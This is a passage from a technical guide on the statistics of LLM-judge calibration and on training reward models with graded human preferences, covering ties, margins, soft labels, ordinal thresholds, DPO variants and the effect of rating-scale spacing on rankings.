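**Unequal steps.** With a single b, the step from 4 to 5 counts the same as the step from 2 to 3. Computing s from a threshold model's category positions instead of the digits can fix this. In the earlier worked example, a slope of 0.63 on those positions gives 0.67 for a 5 against a 4, 0.59 for a 3 against a 2, and 0.77 for a 5 against a 3. The full calculation gave 0.67, 0.60 and 0.78.

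With enough choices, a project can also estimate the steps between categories directly by treating the five categories as players in a Bradley-Terry model. Each category gets a value u, so if A is rated 5 and B is rated 3, the probability of choosing A over B is σ(u_5 − u_3). Fixing one value at zero leaves four to estimate. Unlike positions from a threshold model, these values don't depend on an assumed distribution of responses.

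**Position effects.** Three of the Arena judges, which scored every pair in both orders, preferred the first response 61 to 66% of the time. Coming first shifted the score by about half a point in a response's favour, which at b = 0.5 raises its predicted chance of being chosen from 50% to 56% in an even match. Averaging the scores over both orders removes most of this bias. People may favour one side too, so either the responses need to be shown to them in random order or the model needs a constant for the first position, as in σ(b·s + c).

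**Ties.** Human voters called about 40% of the Arena comparisons ties. Kargi and Salinas left these out when fitting b, so their probabilities apply to voters who have a preference. Counting each tie as half a win roughly halved b and raised the average Elo error by about 7 points. To predict ties as well, a model can require a lead of some size before anyone declares a winner:

P(A wins) = σ(b·s − κ)

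P(B wins) = σ(−b·s − κ)

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With κ = 0.85, two responses with equal scores tie 40% of the time. If b·s is 1, A wins 54% of the time and B wins 14%. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) recommends avoiding ties by making people choose.

When the shape of the curve is unknown, isotonic regression can replace the logistic fit. It assumes only that the probability of choosing the higher-scored response never falls as the score gap grows. Suppose people choose that response 60%, 72%, 68% and 85% of the time at gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with equally many pairs at each gap. The drop from 72% to 68% violates the assumption, so the method replaces both figures with their average and returns 60%, 70%, 70% and 85%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) combines the judge's score with the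 response's length before this regression, and reports that the added step improved the ranking.

Isotonic regression is flexible enough to overfit when data are sparse. If the largest gap occurs in only 12 pairs and the higher-scored response wins them all, it returns a probability of 1 for that gap. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took few distinct values, as ratings do, and that a logistic curve with a slope and an intercept was the most robust default. Fitting judge scores to human ratings rather than choices can also compress the top of the scale. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), isotonic regression on 300 expert scores raised the scores of an overly strict AI jury, but since none could exceed 5, the differences between them shrank.

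### One scale for ratings and comparisons

The fits above treat the ratings as given and the choices as the thing to predict. A joint model instead treats both as noisy evidence about the same latent quality. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, developed one for images and video. It relates the two kinds of judgment by a straight line:

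ω = a · π + d

Here π is a rating and ω is the same impression on the comparison scale. (The original calls the offset b, which is unrelated to the score temperature.) A third parameter, c, allows ratings and comparisons to have different amounts of noise. The comparisons follow Thurstone's Case V, and the ratings are normally distributed around the line. The fit finds the values of a, d, c and the qualities that make all the data most probable.

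One unit on the scale is the distance at which 75% of people choose the better item. At two units 91% do, and at three units 97% do. If a rating point is worth 0.8 units, two responses whose long-run average ratings differ by 2 are 1.6 units apart, and 86% of people would choose the better one. A gap of 2 between single ratings implies a lower probability, because part of the gap is due to chance.

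Ratings were 50% noisier than pairwise comparisons for compressed video and 24% noisier for still images. Ratings also took longer, at 7.7 seconds per image compared with 3.4 seconds per pair. But in a separate group of tasks with known answers, ratings were less noisy for every task except judging the pitch of piano notes. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore advise running a small pilot with both methods.

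Combining ratings with comparisons helps because ratings can link responses to different prompts, and comparisons can separate responses that got the same rating. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) uses ratings to set the broad order and comparisons only for pairs that the ratings left ambiguous.

A project should check the straight-line assumption on its own material. Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues (2018), in *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, found a nearly linear relationship within each video they tested, but the slope differed between videos. Adding comparisons between different videos reduced these differences. When Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality*, merged four collections with more than 4,000 images, they gave each collection its own a, d and c. For text,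 the equivalent would be to fit a separate line for each rating project, and perhaps for each kind of prompt. With only five categories, the threshold model describes the ratings better than a normal curve around a line.

### Modelling the difference between judges and people

A low b shows that people often disagree with a judge but not why. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, add possible reasons to the model. Their method, Bridge, assumes that

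θ_judge = g · θ_human + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

where the x's are features such as length or the use of bold text, and each γ shows how much more the judge rewards that feature than people do. The method first works out θ_judge from the judge's rating probabilities, then uses human labels to fit g, the γ's and a set of human thresholds. For comparisons, the thresholds separate a win, a tie and a loss.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges with 20 to 320 human labels. Even without any features, the fitted model predicted human judgments better than the judges' raw probabilities did.

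When the model included features, all six judges gave long responses less credit than people did. AI judges are usually found to favour length, and Kargi and Salinas observed this too. When a judge's scores were nearly tied, it preferred the longer response 55 to 81% of the time. Both findings can be true because people may like long responses even more. Removing a judge's preference for length without checking human choices could therefore reduce its agreement with people. However, the γ's are only associations, and would change if the model left out something related to length, such as thoroughness.

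Another approach is to train the judge to state the probability itself. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models this way, rewarding each stated probability p with 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 or 0 depending on a single vote. If 70% of voters prefer a response, the expected reward is highest at p = 0.7, so the judge can learn vote shares from single votes alone.

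The trained judges came closest to the vote shares, but fitting one temperature to the untrained model's token probabilities achieved much of the improvement. For Gemma-2-9B, the squared error fell from 0.116 to 0.084 with a fitted temperature and to 0.076 with training. The fitted temperature gave a slightly lower calibration error than training. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the experiment doesn't show that either method recovers the vote shares of real people.

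### How many choices to collect

The standard error of b follows from the gaps and the predicted probabilities:

SE(b) = 1 / √( Σ s² · p · (1 − p) )

Pairs with equal scores add nothing to the sum. The most informative pairs are those where people choose the higher-scored response about 92% of the time, which happens at a gap of 4.8 points if b is 0.5. But a sample with only large gaps can't show whether the curve has the right shape, so it is better to include gaps across the whole range.

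In the Arena study the average gap was around 1.5 points. If every pair had that gap and b were 0.5, each choice would add 0.49 to the sum:

| Choices | Standard error of b | 95% range for the probability at a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.61 to 0.83 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| 1,600 | 0.04 | 0.70 to 0.76 |

A few hundred choices are enough to rule out b = 1, and more than a thousand give a fairly precise curve. This is consistent with Kargi and Salinas, whose estimates settled to within 0.05 after about 50 comparisons per model (2,750 in total, including ties). A calibration check needs a separate set of pairs.

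The formula assumes independent choices. If 400 choices come from 20 people, the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, and the analyst can estimate it by randomly resampling whole people or whole prompts many times and refitting b each time. For the same reason, a fixed budget is usually better spent on many different pairs than on repeated votes for a few. Li and colleagues got better judges from 50,000 pairs with one vote each than from 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, although the two training methods also differed.

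Fitting b separately for small groups can increase the error. When Kargi and Salinas fitted b for each language, the average Elo error for Czech, which had only 217 prompts, rose from 80.8 to 102.7 points. For ten of the 13 languages, the error changed by no more than 5 points in either direction.

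## Training on comparisons that say how much better

Graded comparisons don't have to be derived from two separate ratings, because each label already describes the pair. Meta collected such labels for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), where annotators could call their preferred response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". But the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the winner, so the developer still has to decide how the strength of the preference should affect training.

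Most developers discard the strength of each preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, says that the most common practice is to keep only the winner and that using the strength has not become standard. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta collected four levels of preference for Llama 3, then treated the top two as the same and threw away the pairs with the other two labels.

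### Margins, weights and soft labels

Let Δ be the reward gap r_A − r_B. If an annotator prefers A, the ordinary loss is −log σ(Δ). Developers who also use the strength of the preference have mostly changed this loss in one of three ways, with constants they set by hand.

The Llama 2 team subtracted a margin m from the gap:

−log σ(Δ − m)

"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" tested a set of small margins and a set of large ones, both increasing with the strength of the preference label. A margin can also be the difference between two individual ratings, so a response rated 5 compared with one rated 2 would give a margin of 3.

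For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by a weight w instead:

−w · log σ(Δ)

They compare this to repeated sampling, because a pair with a weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies of the pair.

Apple used soft labels for the models behind its Apple Intelligence features. Its 2024 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes a loss that encourages a higher preference probability for a stronger label. Apple's annotators also graded each response on its own, for example for truthfulness, and these grades served as an extra constraint on the reward model. The follow-up report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), again pairs a preference loss with individual grades. Afsharrad and colleagues illustrate the soft-label method with the probabilities in the last column:

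| Label | Small margin | Large margin | Weight | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly (or much) better | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 0 | – | 0.65 |

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 appear as both margins and weights, but their meaning differs between the two uses. A margin is in the same units as the reward, so a margin of 3 corresponds to a factor of 20 in the odds. For weights, only the ratios matter, because tripling all of them does little more than change the speed of training.

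### The reward gap each loss aims for

Suppose many annotators compare the same pair, and some label A "significantly better" while the rest give B that label. Training lowers the loss until the gap reaches its target, the point where the pull from annotators who prefer A balances the pull from those who prefer B.

**Soft labels** give a target gap of log(p/(1 − p)), even with a single annotator. The four labels in the table give gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Although the probabilities are evenly spaced, the top two gaps differ by 1.21 and the bottom two by 0.48. The top value matters most, and raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 would increase its gap to 4.60. When annotators disagree, the target is calculated from the average of their soft labels.

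If annotators on both sides use equally strong labels, a weight multiplies the pull in both directions equally. The target is then log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of annotators who prefer A, the same as in the ordinary loss. Labels of unequal strength can shift the target. If three annotators call A slightly better (a weight of 1 each) and one calls B much better (a weight of 3), the two sides balance and the target is zero, even though three of the four annotators prefer A.

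**A margin** changes the target. The pulls balance when

q · σ(m − Δ) = (1 − q) · σ(m + Δ)

With q = 0.9 and m = 1, the solution is Δ = 3.10, compared with 2.20 for no margin. When m is large, both sigmoid terms are close to 1 at small gaps, so each majority or minority label contributes a gradient of nearly full strength. Because there are more majority labels, the gap keeps growing until it approaches or passes the margin.

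| Loss for "significantly better" | Target if 60% prefer A | Target if 90% prefer A | Target if all prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41 | 2.20 | no limit |
| Weight of 3 | 0.41 | 2.20 | no limit |
| Margin of 1 | 0.73 | 3.10 | no limit |
| Margin of 3 | 2.32 | 5.08 | no limit |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.36 | 1.82 | 2.94 |

With a margin of 3, a 60% majority produces a gap of 2.32, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a preference probability of 91%. Rewards trained with margins therefore need a new score temperature before anyone uses them to predict choices. The Llama 2 team saw this stretching in practice, with margins pushing reward scores towards two groups, one high and one low, and larger margins making the split more pronounced. They warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution. According to *Reinforcement Learning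 from Human Feedback*, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

The last column matters most in practice because a typical dataset has only one label for each pair. HelpSteer2-Preference started with three to five annotators per pair, but Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar labels into one. They then dropped the 10% of pairs whose three labels were still far apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This cleaning raised Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, from 0.49 to 0.88. It also removed most of the disagreement that would have given the ordinary and weighted losses a finite target. Evidence from similar pairs with the opposite preference then limits the gaps, as does stopping training early. Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley-Terry models for one pass through the data because longer training led to overfitting.

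### How hard each label pulls

When training stops before it reaches the target, the strength of the pull at each gap matters too. For a single "significantly better" label in favour of A, the pull towards a larger gap is:

| Current gap | Ordinary | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 | Soft label of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
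| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

A weight has its largest effect on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. A margin adds almost nothing on those pairs, because the gradient of the ordinary loss is already near its maximum, but it keeps widening the gap between the two scores on pairs that the model ranks correctly by a wide lead. Only the soft label narrows the gap, which it does once the gap exceeds 2.94.

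Wang and colleagues compare the losses themselves in similar cases. At a reward gap of 1, a "much better" label has a loss of 2.13 with a margin of 3 and 0.94 with a weight of 3. They argue that such a high loss on a correct prediction could lead the model away from it. This can't be right for the pair itself, because the margin pushes the model to widen the gap, which makes the same prediction more confident. The two methods' gradients are also about the same size at a gap of 1. The danger is that the rewards for other pairs may get worse while the model widens a gap that already had the right sign.

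Weights also change how a reward model resolves conflicts between pairs. Suppose a model can't distinguish medical questions from requests for poems and has to learn one reward for citing a source. In 100 medical pairs the response with a source is much better, and in 150 poetry pairs the response without one is slightly better. Without weights, the learned reward for citing a source is log(100/150) = −0.41. With a weight of 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", it becomes log(300/150) = +0.69. This is sensible if "much better" means that more is at stake, but if it means only that annotators were more certain, the weights make easy judgments count for more than a larger number of hard ones.

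Wang and colleagues justify weighting differently, saying that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences. Reducing the influence of noisier labels is reasonable, but a mistaken "much better" label then does three times the damage of a mistaken "slightly better" one.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that combining soft labels with margins was especially effective on strong preferences. On those pairs, soft labels kept the training loss from falling too quickly, as expected of a loss with a finite target.

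### Learning the thresholds from the labels

Afsharrad and colleagues object that all three methods modify the loss without a model of how annotators choose a label. They propose ordinal regression, which applies the threshold idea to the reward gap. The annotator forms an impression of the difference between A and B, which is Δ plus logistic noise, and reports the category in which it falls. With three strengths of preference and symmetric thresholds τ_1, τ_2 and τ_3,

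P(A much better) = σ(Δ − τ_3)

P(A better) = σ(Δ − τ_2) − σ(Δ − τ_3)

P(A slightly better) = σ(Δ − τ_1) − σ(Δ − τ_2)

P(about equal) = σ(Δ + τ_1) − σ(Δ − τ_1)

Reversing the sign of Δ gives the probabilities for B. The loss is the negative log probability of the annotator's label, and training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together. To keep the thresholds in order, the software represents each step between them as an exponential, which is always positive.

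If annotators have to pick a side, τ_1 is zero and the three probabilities for A add up to σ(Δ). The model makes the same prediction as Bradley-Terry about which response wins, and also predicts the strength of the label. Suppose the other two thresholds are 1.5 and 3, and the reward gap is 2. The model predicts that annotators will call A much better 27% of the time, better 35% and slightly better 26%. They will prefer B in the remaining 12%, mostly slightly.

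Unlike a margin or a weight, a single label from the middle of this scale gives the gap a finite target. "Slightly better" is most likely when the gap is 0.75 and "better" when it is 2.25, each halfway between the label's two thresholds. Beyond that point the loss rises, because a larger gap makes a stronger label more likely. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

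The labels are also informative about large gaps, where simple choices are not. With these thresholds, the standard statistical measure of information (Fisher information) shows how many simple choices one graded label is worth when estimating Δ:

| True reward gap | Chance that A wins | Simple choices per graded label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 11 |

At a gap of 4, nearly everyone picks A, so another vote for A adds little information about the size of the gap. But a mixture of "better" and "much better" labels still shows roughly how large the gap is. This depends on annotators sharing the same thresholds and on the noise following the assumed distribution.

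Afsharrad and colleagues tried a second version, the all-threshold loss. It treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question (is the preference stronger than this?) and adds up the logistic losses. A prediction on the wrong side of three thresholds therefore gets a larger loss than one on the wrong side of a single threshold, but the loss no longer comes from a probability for each label.

### When the thresholds should be symmetric

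The formulas above use the same thresholds for A and B. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this must be so if swapping the two responses mirrors the labels. The chance of "A much better" at a gap of Δ then equals the chance of "B much better" at a gap of −Δ. If B's outermost threshold is τ_−3, then σ(Δ − τ_3) = σ(Δ + τ_−3) for every Δ, so τ_−3 = −τ_3. The same argument applies to each inner threshold in turn, so symmetry halves the number of thresholds to learn.

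Afsharrad and colleagues also offer an asymmetric version, reasoning that people may hesitate more over strong praise than over strong criticism. But "A is much better than B" and "B is much worse than A" are the same label. If the order of the responses is arbitrary, only a preference for the first or second position can make the thresholds asymmetric. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, which hints at such a preference. Most of the difference is in the "slightly better" labels, and Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. Showing the responses in random order, and swapping them at random in training, would balance out either effect without extra thresholds. In Afsharrad and colleagues' experiments, the symmetric version usually did better.

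### Why rewards and thresholds can grow without limit

The learned thresholds have a weakness that hand-set constants avoid. Suppose the model has placed every training pair in the right category, including a pair labelled "better" with a gap of 2.25, between thresholds of 1.5 and 3. Multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number keeps every pair in its category but moves it further from the edges:

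| Multiplier | Thresholds | Gap | Probability of the label "better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 and 3 | 2.25 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 3 and 6 | 4.5 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 6 and 12 | 9 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 15 and 30 | 22.5 | 0.999 |

The loss therefore falls towards zero as the multiplier grows, and no finite solution is best. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this for both of their losses, assuming the model can put every training example in its category. No model can do that if several annotators label each pair and disagree. The loss from a misplaced label grows in proportion to the multiplier and eventually outweighs the gains. But a large language model trained on one label per pair can often memorise every label.

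Afsharrad and colleagues address this by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared thresholds, which they state ensures a finite solution. The penalty keeps the thresholds finite, and therefore also the gaps for "slightly better" and "better". It doesn't limit the gap for a pair labelled "much better", because the loss for that pair, −log σ(Δ − τ_3), keeps falling as Δ grows. If the model can fit those pairs perfectly, a penalty on the rewards themselves or an early stop would still be necessary.

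The penalty also affects what the rewards mean. In Thurstone's model, the inconsistency of annotators sets the unit of the scale. If the model fits every label, it leaves no inconsistency to set the unit. λ sets it instead, so one hand-picked number has replaced several. The relative spacing of the thresholds may still be informative, but σ(Δ) is not a preference probability until someone fits a score temperature to held-out choices.

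Averaging the labels before training has the same effect, but milder. The mean of three annotators' labels is more consistent than one annotator's label, so fitting thresholds to these means underestimates the noise in a single person's labels. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a label of 0 arises only from averaging, since annotators couldn't call two responses equal. Wang and colleagues dropped the pairs with widely spread labels, so a 0 can come only from slight preferences on opposite sides. The threshold model treats these opposing preferences as a single impression near the middle.

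### Older models of graded comparisons

Afsharrad and colleagues describe their work as the first principled mathematical framework for using such labels to train reward models, and write that nobody had applied ordinal regression to preference learning. The first claim may hold for reward models, but the second is too broad. Cattelan attributes the same approach to a 1992 paper by the statistician Alan Agresti, who modelled comparisons with grades such as "strong preference" and "mild preference" as

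P(label ≤ h) = F(τ_h − μ_A + μ_B)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the qualities of the two items, h numbers the labels from least to most favourable to A, and F is the logistic or the normal curve. Agresti's thresholds are symmetric too. Replacing the qualities with the outputs of a reward model gives the likelihood that Afsharrad and colleagues use. Their contribution is to learn the qualities from text with a neural network, and to analyse and control the resulting growth.

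With only three labels (A wins, tie, B wins), Agresti's model reduces to one that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967. If it uses the normal curve, it reduces instead to one that W. A. Glenn and H. A. David proposed in 1960. In the Viennese university data, the normal version puts London 0.432 ahead of Paris, with a tie threshold of 0.153. It therefore predicts that 61% of students prefer London, 28% prefer Paris and 11% have no preference. The actual shares were 61%, 30% and 9%.

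Rao and Kupper's formula is the one given earlier for predicting ties from an AI judge's scores, with σ(Δ − κ) for a win. Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. In that model, the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

P(tie) = ν · √( P(A wins) · P(B wins) )

Suppose equally good responses tie 40% of the time, which requires κ = 0.85 or ν = 1.33. At a gap of 2, the two models give different results:

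| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share of decided votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Kupper | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Davidson | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

In Davidson's model, A's share of the votes that aren't ties is always σ(Δ), so the rewards keep their Bradley-Terry meaning whether or not raters can call a tie. In Rao and Kupper's model, the same reward gap implies a larger share. Switching between the two models therefore changes the scale of the rewards, even if the data are identical. Davidson's model is the three-label case of another family that Agresti described, which compares neighbouring categories as the rating scale model does.

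A single tie parameter can be too simple. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* reports errors of more than 10% in predicted ties when it fits either model to Chatbot Arena votes. The error fell about a hundredfold when each chatbot was given its own effect on the probability of a tie. Graded labels may need similar flexibility. For example, "slightly better" might cover a wider range of gaps for poems than for arithmetic.

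The older literature also allowed for differences between raters, which the reward-model version leaves out. Cattelan describes work by Ulf Böckenholt and William Dillon in which consumers used five labels to compare drinks and cigarette brands. They sorted the consumers into groups with different thresholds, because some people use only part of the scale. The same problem arises in AI data when an annotator never chooses "significantly better".

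### When a soft label is unbiased

Liu and colleagues give soft labels a justification that the hand-set versions lack. They assign each label a number between 0 and 1 and require the average over annotators to equal the share of the population that prefers A. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and the labels "better", "same" and "worse" count as 1, 0.5 and 0. If 60% of annotators say "better" and 40% say "same", the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the labels are unbiased. When labels are unbiased, graded labels and simple choices lead to the same rewards with unlimited data. With limited data, the bound on how badly the model can overfit is equal or smaller for graded labels.

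Liu and colleagues call the condition "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's 1907 account of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average of 787 guesses was within one pound of the true weight. They suggest bringing annotators closer to this condition by telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

This gives the words a definite meaning, but it doesn't ensure that the average is right. Suppose 90% of people prefer A, every annotator knows this, and the two nearest labels stand for 0.75 and 1. The ratings would average 0.9 only if 60% of annotators chose the higher label and 40% chose the lower one. If each annotator picks the nearest value, they all choose 1 and the target gap becomes infinite. Annotators also have to guess what other people prefer rather than report their own preferences, and their guesses may be wrong in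 the same direction.

The condition also rules out one natural choice, which is to set the constants to the rate at which a second person agrees with a label. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with 90% of people preferring the better response, and half are close, with 60% preferring it. A second person agrees with the first 82% of the time on clear pairs and 52% on close ones, or 67% overall. A soft label of 0.67 for every vote is accurate on average. But a reward model that learns to recognise the clear pairs will fit the average of their labels, which are 0.67 nine times out of ten and 0.33 otherwise. That average is 0.64, which gives a gap of 0.56 instead of the correct 2.20. Plain labels of 1 and 0 would average 0.9 and give the correct gap.

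The disagreement is counted twice here, once in the softened labels and again in the votes for the other side. Soft labels computed from individual ratings can have the same problem. The probability of 0.78 calculated earlier for ratings of 5 and 3 is the best estimate for one pair on its own. A model that pools many similar pairs with such labels would learn gaps that are too small, because each label is already softened to account for errors that would average out across the pairs.

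A developer can check for this on a sample of pairs with many votes each, by comparing the average soft label with the share of votes for each kind of pair. If the soft labels are consistently closer to 0.5 than the vote shares, they are too cautious for a model that generalises well.

### The same choices in DPO

All of these losses carry over to DPO, with the scaled log-ratio in place of the reward gap. Subtracting a margin gives DPO with an offset:

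−log σ(β · h − m)

where h is the bracketed term in the DPO formula, the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. The effect of the margin now depends on β. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires h to be 10 higher to reach the same loss, and with β = 0.5 it requires only 2. A margin tuned for one value of β will not suit another. Afsharrad and colleagues write out the ordinal version for DPO as well but leave testing it to future work.

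*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues against aiming for the labelled probability at all. Its loss multiplies the log-ratio by 2p − 1:

−log σ( (2p − 1) · β · h )

The multiplier is 0.9 for a soft label of 0.95, 0.3 for 0.65 and zero for 0.5, so evenly matched pairs have no effect. At the start of training, when h is zero, this loss has the same gradient as the ordinary soft-label loss. The ordinary version stops widening the gap once the model's probability matches p. The geometric version keeps widening it for any p above 0.5, so the soft label affects only how fast the gap grows, much as a weight does.

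The argument for this approach is that a model can predict preferences accurately without producing good text. The paper illustrates this with a toy problem of 100 options whose reward rises steadily from the first to the last, with training data clustered around options 20 and 70. A model trained with ordinary soft labels learned the preferences accurately, but its most likely choice was still in the low-reward cluster around option 20, because that cluster was so common in the data. Ordinary DPO and the geometric version moved more probability to the better options.

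But the toy problem gives the reward and the original data equal influence, as if β were 1. In DPO, the trained model's probability of choosing an option is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), so a smaller β would also shift the model towards high rewards, without exaggerating the learned preferences. Projects that need accurate preference probabilities as well as good text have reason to adjust β first.

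### Comparing comparisons

Hand-set margins depend on numbers that annotators may use inconsistently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, replace them with a second kind of comparison. An annotator sees two pairs, each with a known winner, and says in which pair the winner is further ahead. The model's current gap for the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

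−log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak)

If the weaker pair has a gap of 0.8, training pushes the stronger pair's gap above 0.8, and no one has to specify by how much. The approach draws on MACBETH, a method from decision analysis, and is consistent with Suppes and Winet's result that the order of the differences can, in principle, determine a whole scale.

With this formula, a model could also lower the loss by shrinking or reversing the weaker gap. To prevent this, Chittepu and colleagues treat Δ_weak as a fixed number at each step, so that only the stronger pair's rewards change. In their DPO version, they also limit the margin to a set range and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the model, because otherwise the margins grew and the loss became unstable. Training took 1.24 times as long as ordinary DPO for the same number of steps. Two comparisons of this kind per original pair were enough, and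 using many more made the results worse.

The model learns directly only from the stronger preference in each pair, so the way the developer selects pairs affects how much influence each preference has. If the developer pairs preferences at random, one that is stronger than 90% of the others will be the stronger of its pair nine times out of ten, while one near the bottom almost never will be. Random pairing therefore gives strong preferences more weight, in addition to the effect of the margin. The developer can instead pair every preference with the same number of weaker ones, which gives all preferences about equal influence.

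The question to annotators also needs careful wording. An annotator asked which of two preferences is stronger could be judging how certain they are of each winner, how far apart the responses are, or how much the difference matters. For example, they may be equally certain that a response with a spelling mistake and one with a dangerous dosage should each lose, even though the dosage matters more. When the two pairs come from different prompts, importance seems the most natural reading, which might help a project that wants to trade off gains across prompts.

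### Rewards as distributions over ratings

The methods so far give each response a single number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead has a language model assign a probability to every rating on a scale, then computes the chance that one response's rating exceeds the other's:

P(A over B) = Σ_k P(A gets k) · P(B gets less than k)

Wang, Zhang and Choi tried this probability of superiority for interpreting AI judges' output, but here the model learns the distributions from preferences. If some raters love a response and others hate it, its distribution can have two peaks, which a single reward can't represent. However, the formula treats the ratings of A and B as independent, so it can't show whether the people who love A are the ones who hate B.

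It also leaves out ties. If two identical responses each have an equal chance of every rating from 1 to 5, each beats the other 40% of the time, and they tie the other 20%. Counting half of the ties as wins for each response would turn the result into a proper preference probability.

Even finely graded comparisons don't show where a response belongs on the rating scale. The loss always falls when the winner's probability moves towards the top rating and the loser's towards the bottom, so a mediocre response that beats a terrible one can end up with the highest rating. The paper's solution is to label some responses "good", "normal" or "bad" and train the model to keep each labelled response's probability within the matching part of the scale.

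## When spacing or unit changes the conclusion

The spacing between rating categories can change which of two models has the higher average. Suppose model X gets a 4 on every prompt, while model Y gets a 5 on 45% of prompts and a 3 on the rest. X has the higher average on the raw ratings, 4.0 to 3.9. Y has the higher average on the normal-curve positions from the earlier worked example (−0.69 for a 3, 0.13 for a 4 and 1.27 for a 5), 0.19 to 0.13. The positions for a pool with a long lower tail fit the same shares of ratings equally well, but on those X has the higher average, 0.38 to 0.16.

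Y scores higher than X when the step from 4 to 5 is more than 1.22 (0.55/0.45) times the step from 3 to 4. The ratio of these steps is 1 for the digits, 1.39 for the normal pool and 0.61 for the long-tailed one, so Y scores higher only with the normal pool.

The two models are close by any measure that allows for human disagreement. With the normal-curve positions and the slope of 0.63 fitted earlier, people would choose Y's response 51% of the time. But X's lead on the digits can still look solid, because with 500 prompts it is 2.2 standard errors, enough to pass the usual 5% significance test. Y's lead on the normal-curve positions is only 1.4 standard errors, which is not enough to pass.

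### Rankings that survive any rescoring

A simple check shows whether a different spacing could reverse two averages. If category k has the score u_k, then

average score = u_1 + Σ (u_(k+1) − u_k) · P(rating > k)

Each step between categories counts in proportion to the share of ratings above it. The difference between two models is therefore a weighted sum of their differences at the cut points, with the steps as weights:

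| Share of ratings | X | Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Above 3 | 100% | 45% | +55 points |
| Above 4 | 0% | 45% | −45 points |

The weights are positive in any scoring that keeps the categories in order. If one model has at least as large a share as the other above every cut point, and a larger share above at least one, no such scoring can rank that model lower. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. If each model has the larger share above some cut point, as here, widening the step at that point enough puts that model ahead. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, by Caspar Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur, proves the equivalent rule for regressions, where the analyst runs one regression per cut point and checks whether the coefficients all have the same sign.

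A failed dominance check doesn't always mean much. Suppose two models each answer 500 prompts, and model A has larger shares of ratings above 2, 3 and 4 (95%, 80% and 40%) than model B (92%, 74% and 33%). But A gets five 1s and B gets three, so A doesn't dominate B. If the other steps are equal, though, B has the higher average only if the step from 1 to 2 is more than 40 times as large as each of them. That ratio would be absurd as a description of how raters space the categories, though it might not be as a statement of importance if one of the answers rated 1 recommended a fatal dosage.

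Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how uneven a scoring has to be before it reverses a result. Their index, C, is the standard deviation of the steps divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale. The normal-curve positions have a C of 0.13 and the long-tailed ones 0.26. Reversing the order of X and Y requires a C of only 0.04, while reversing A and B requires 0.85.

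### The dispute over happiness scales

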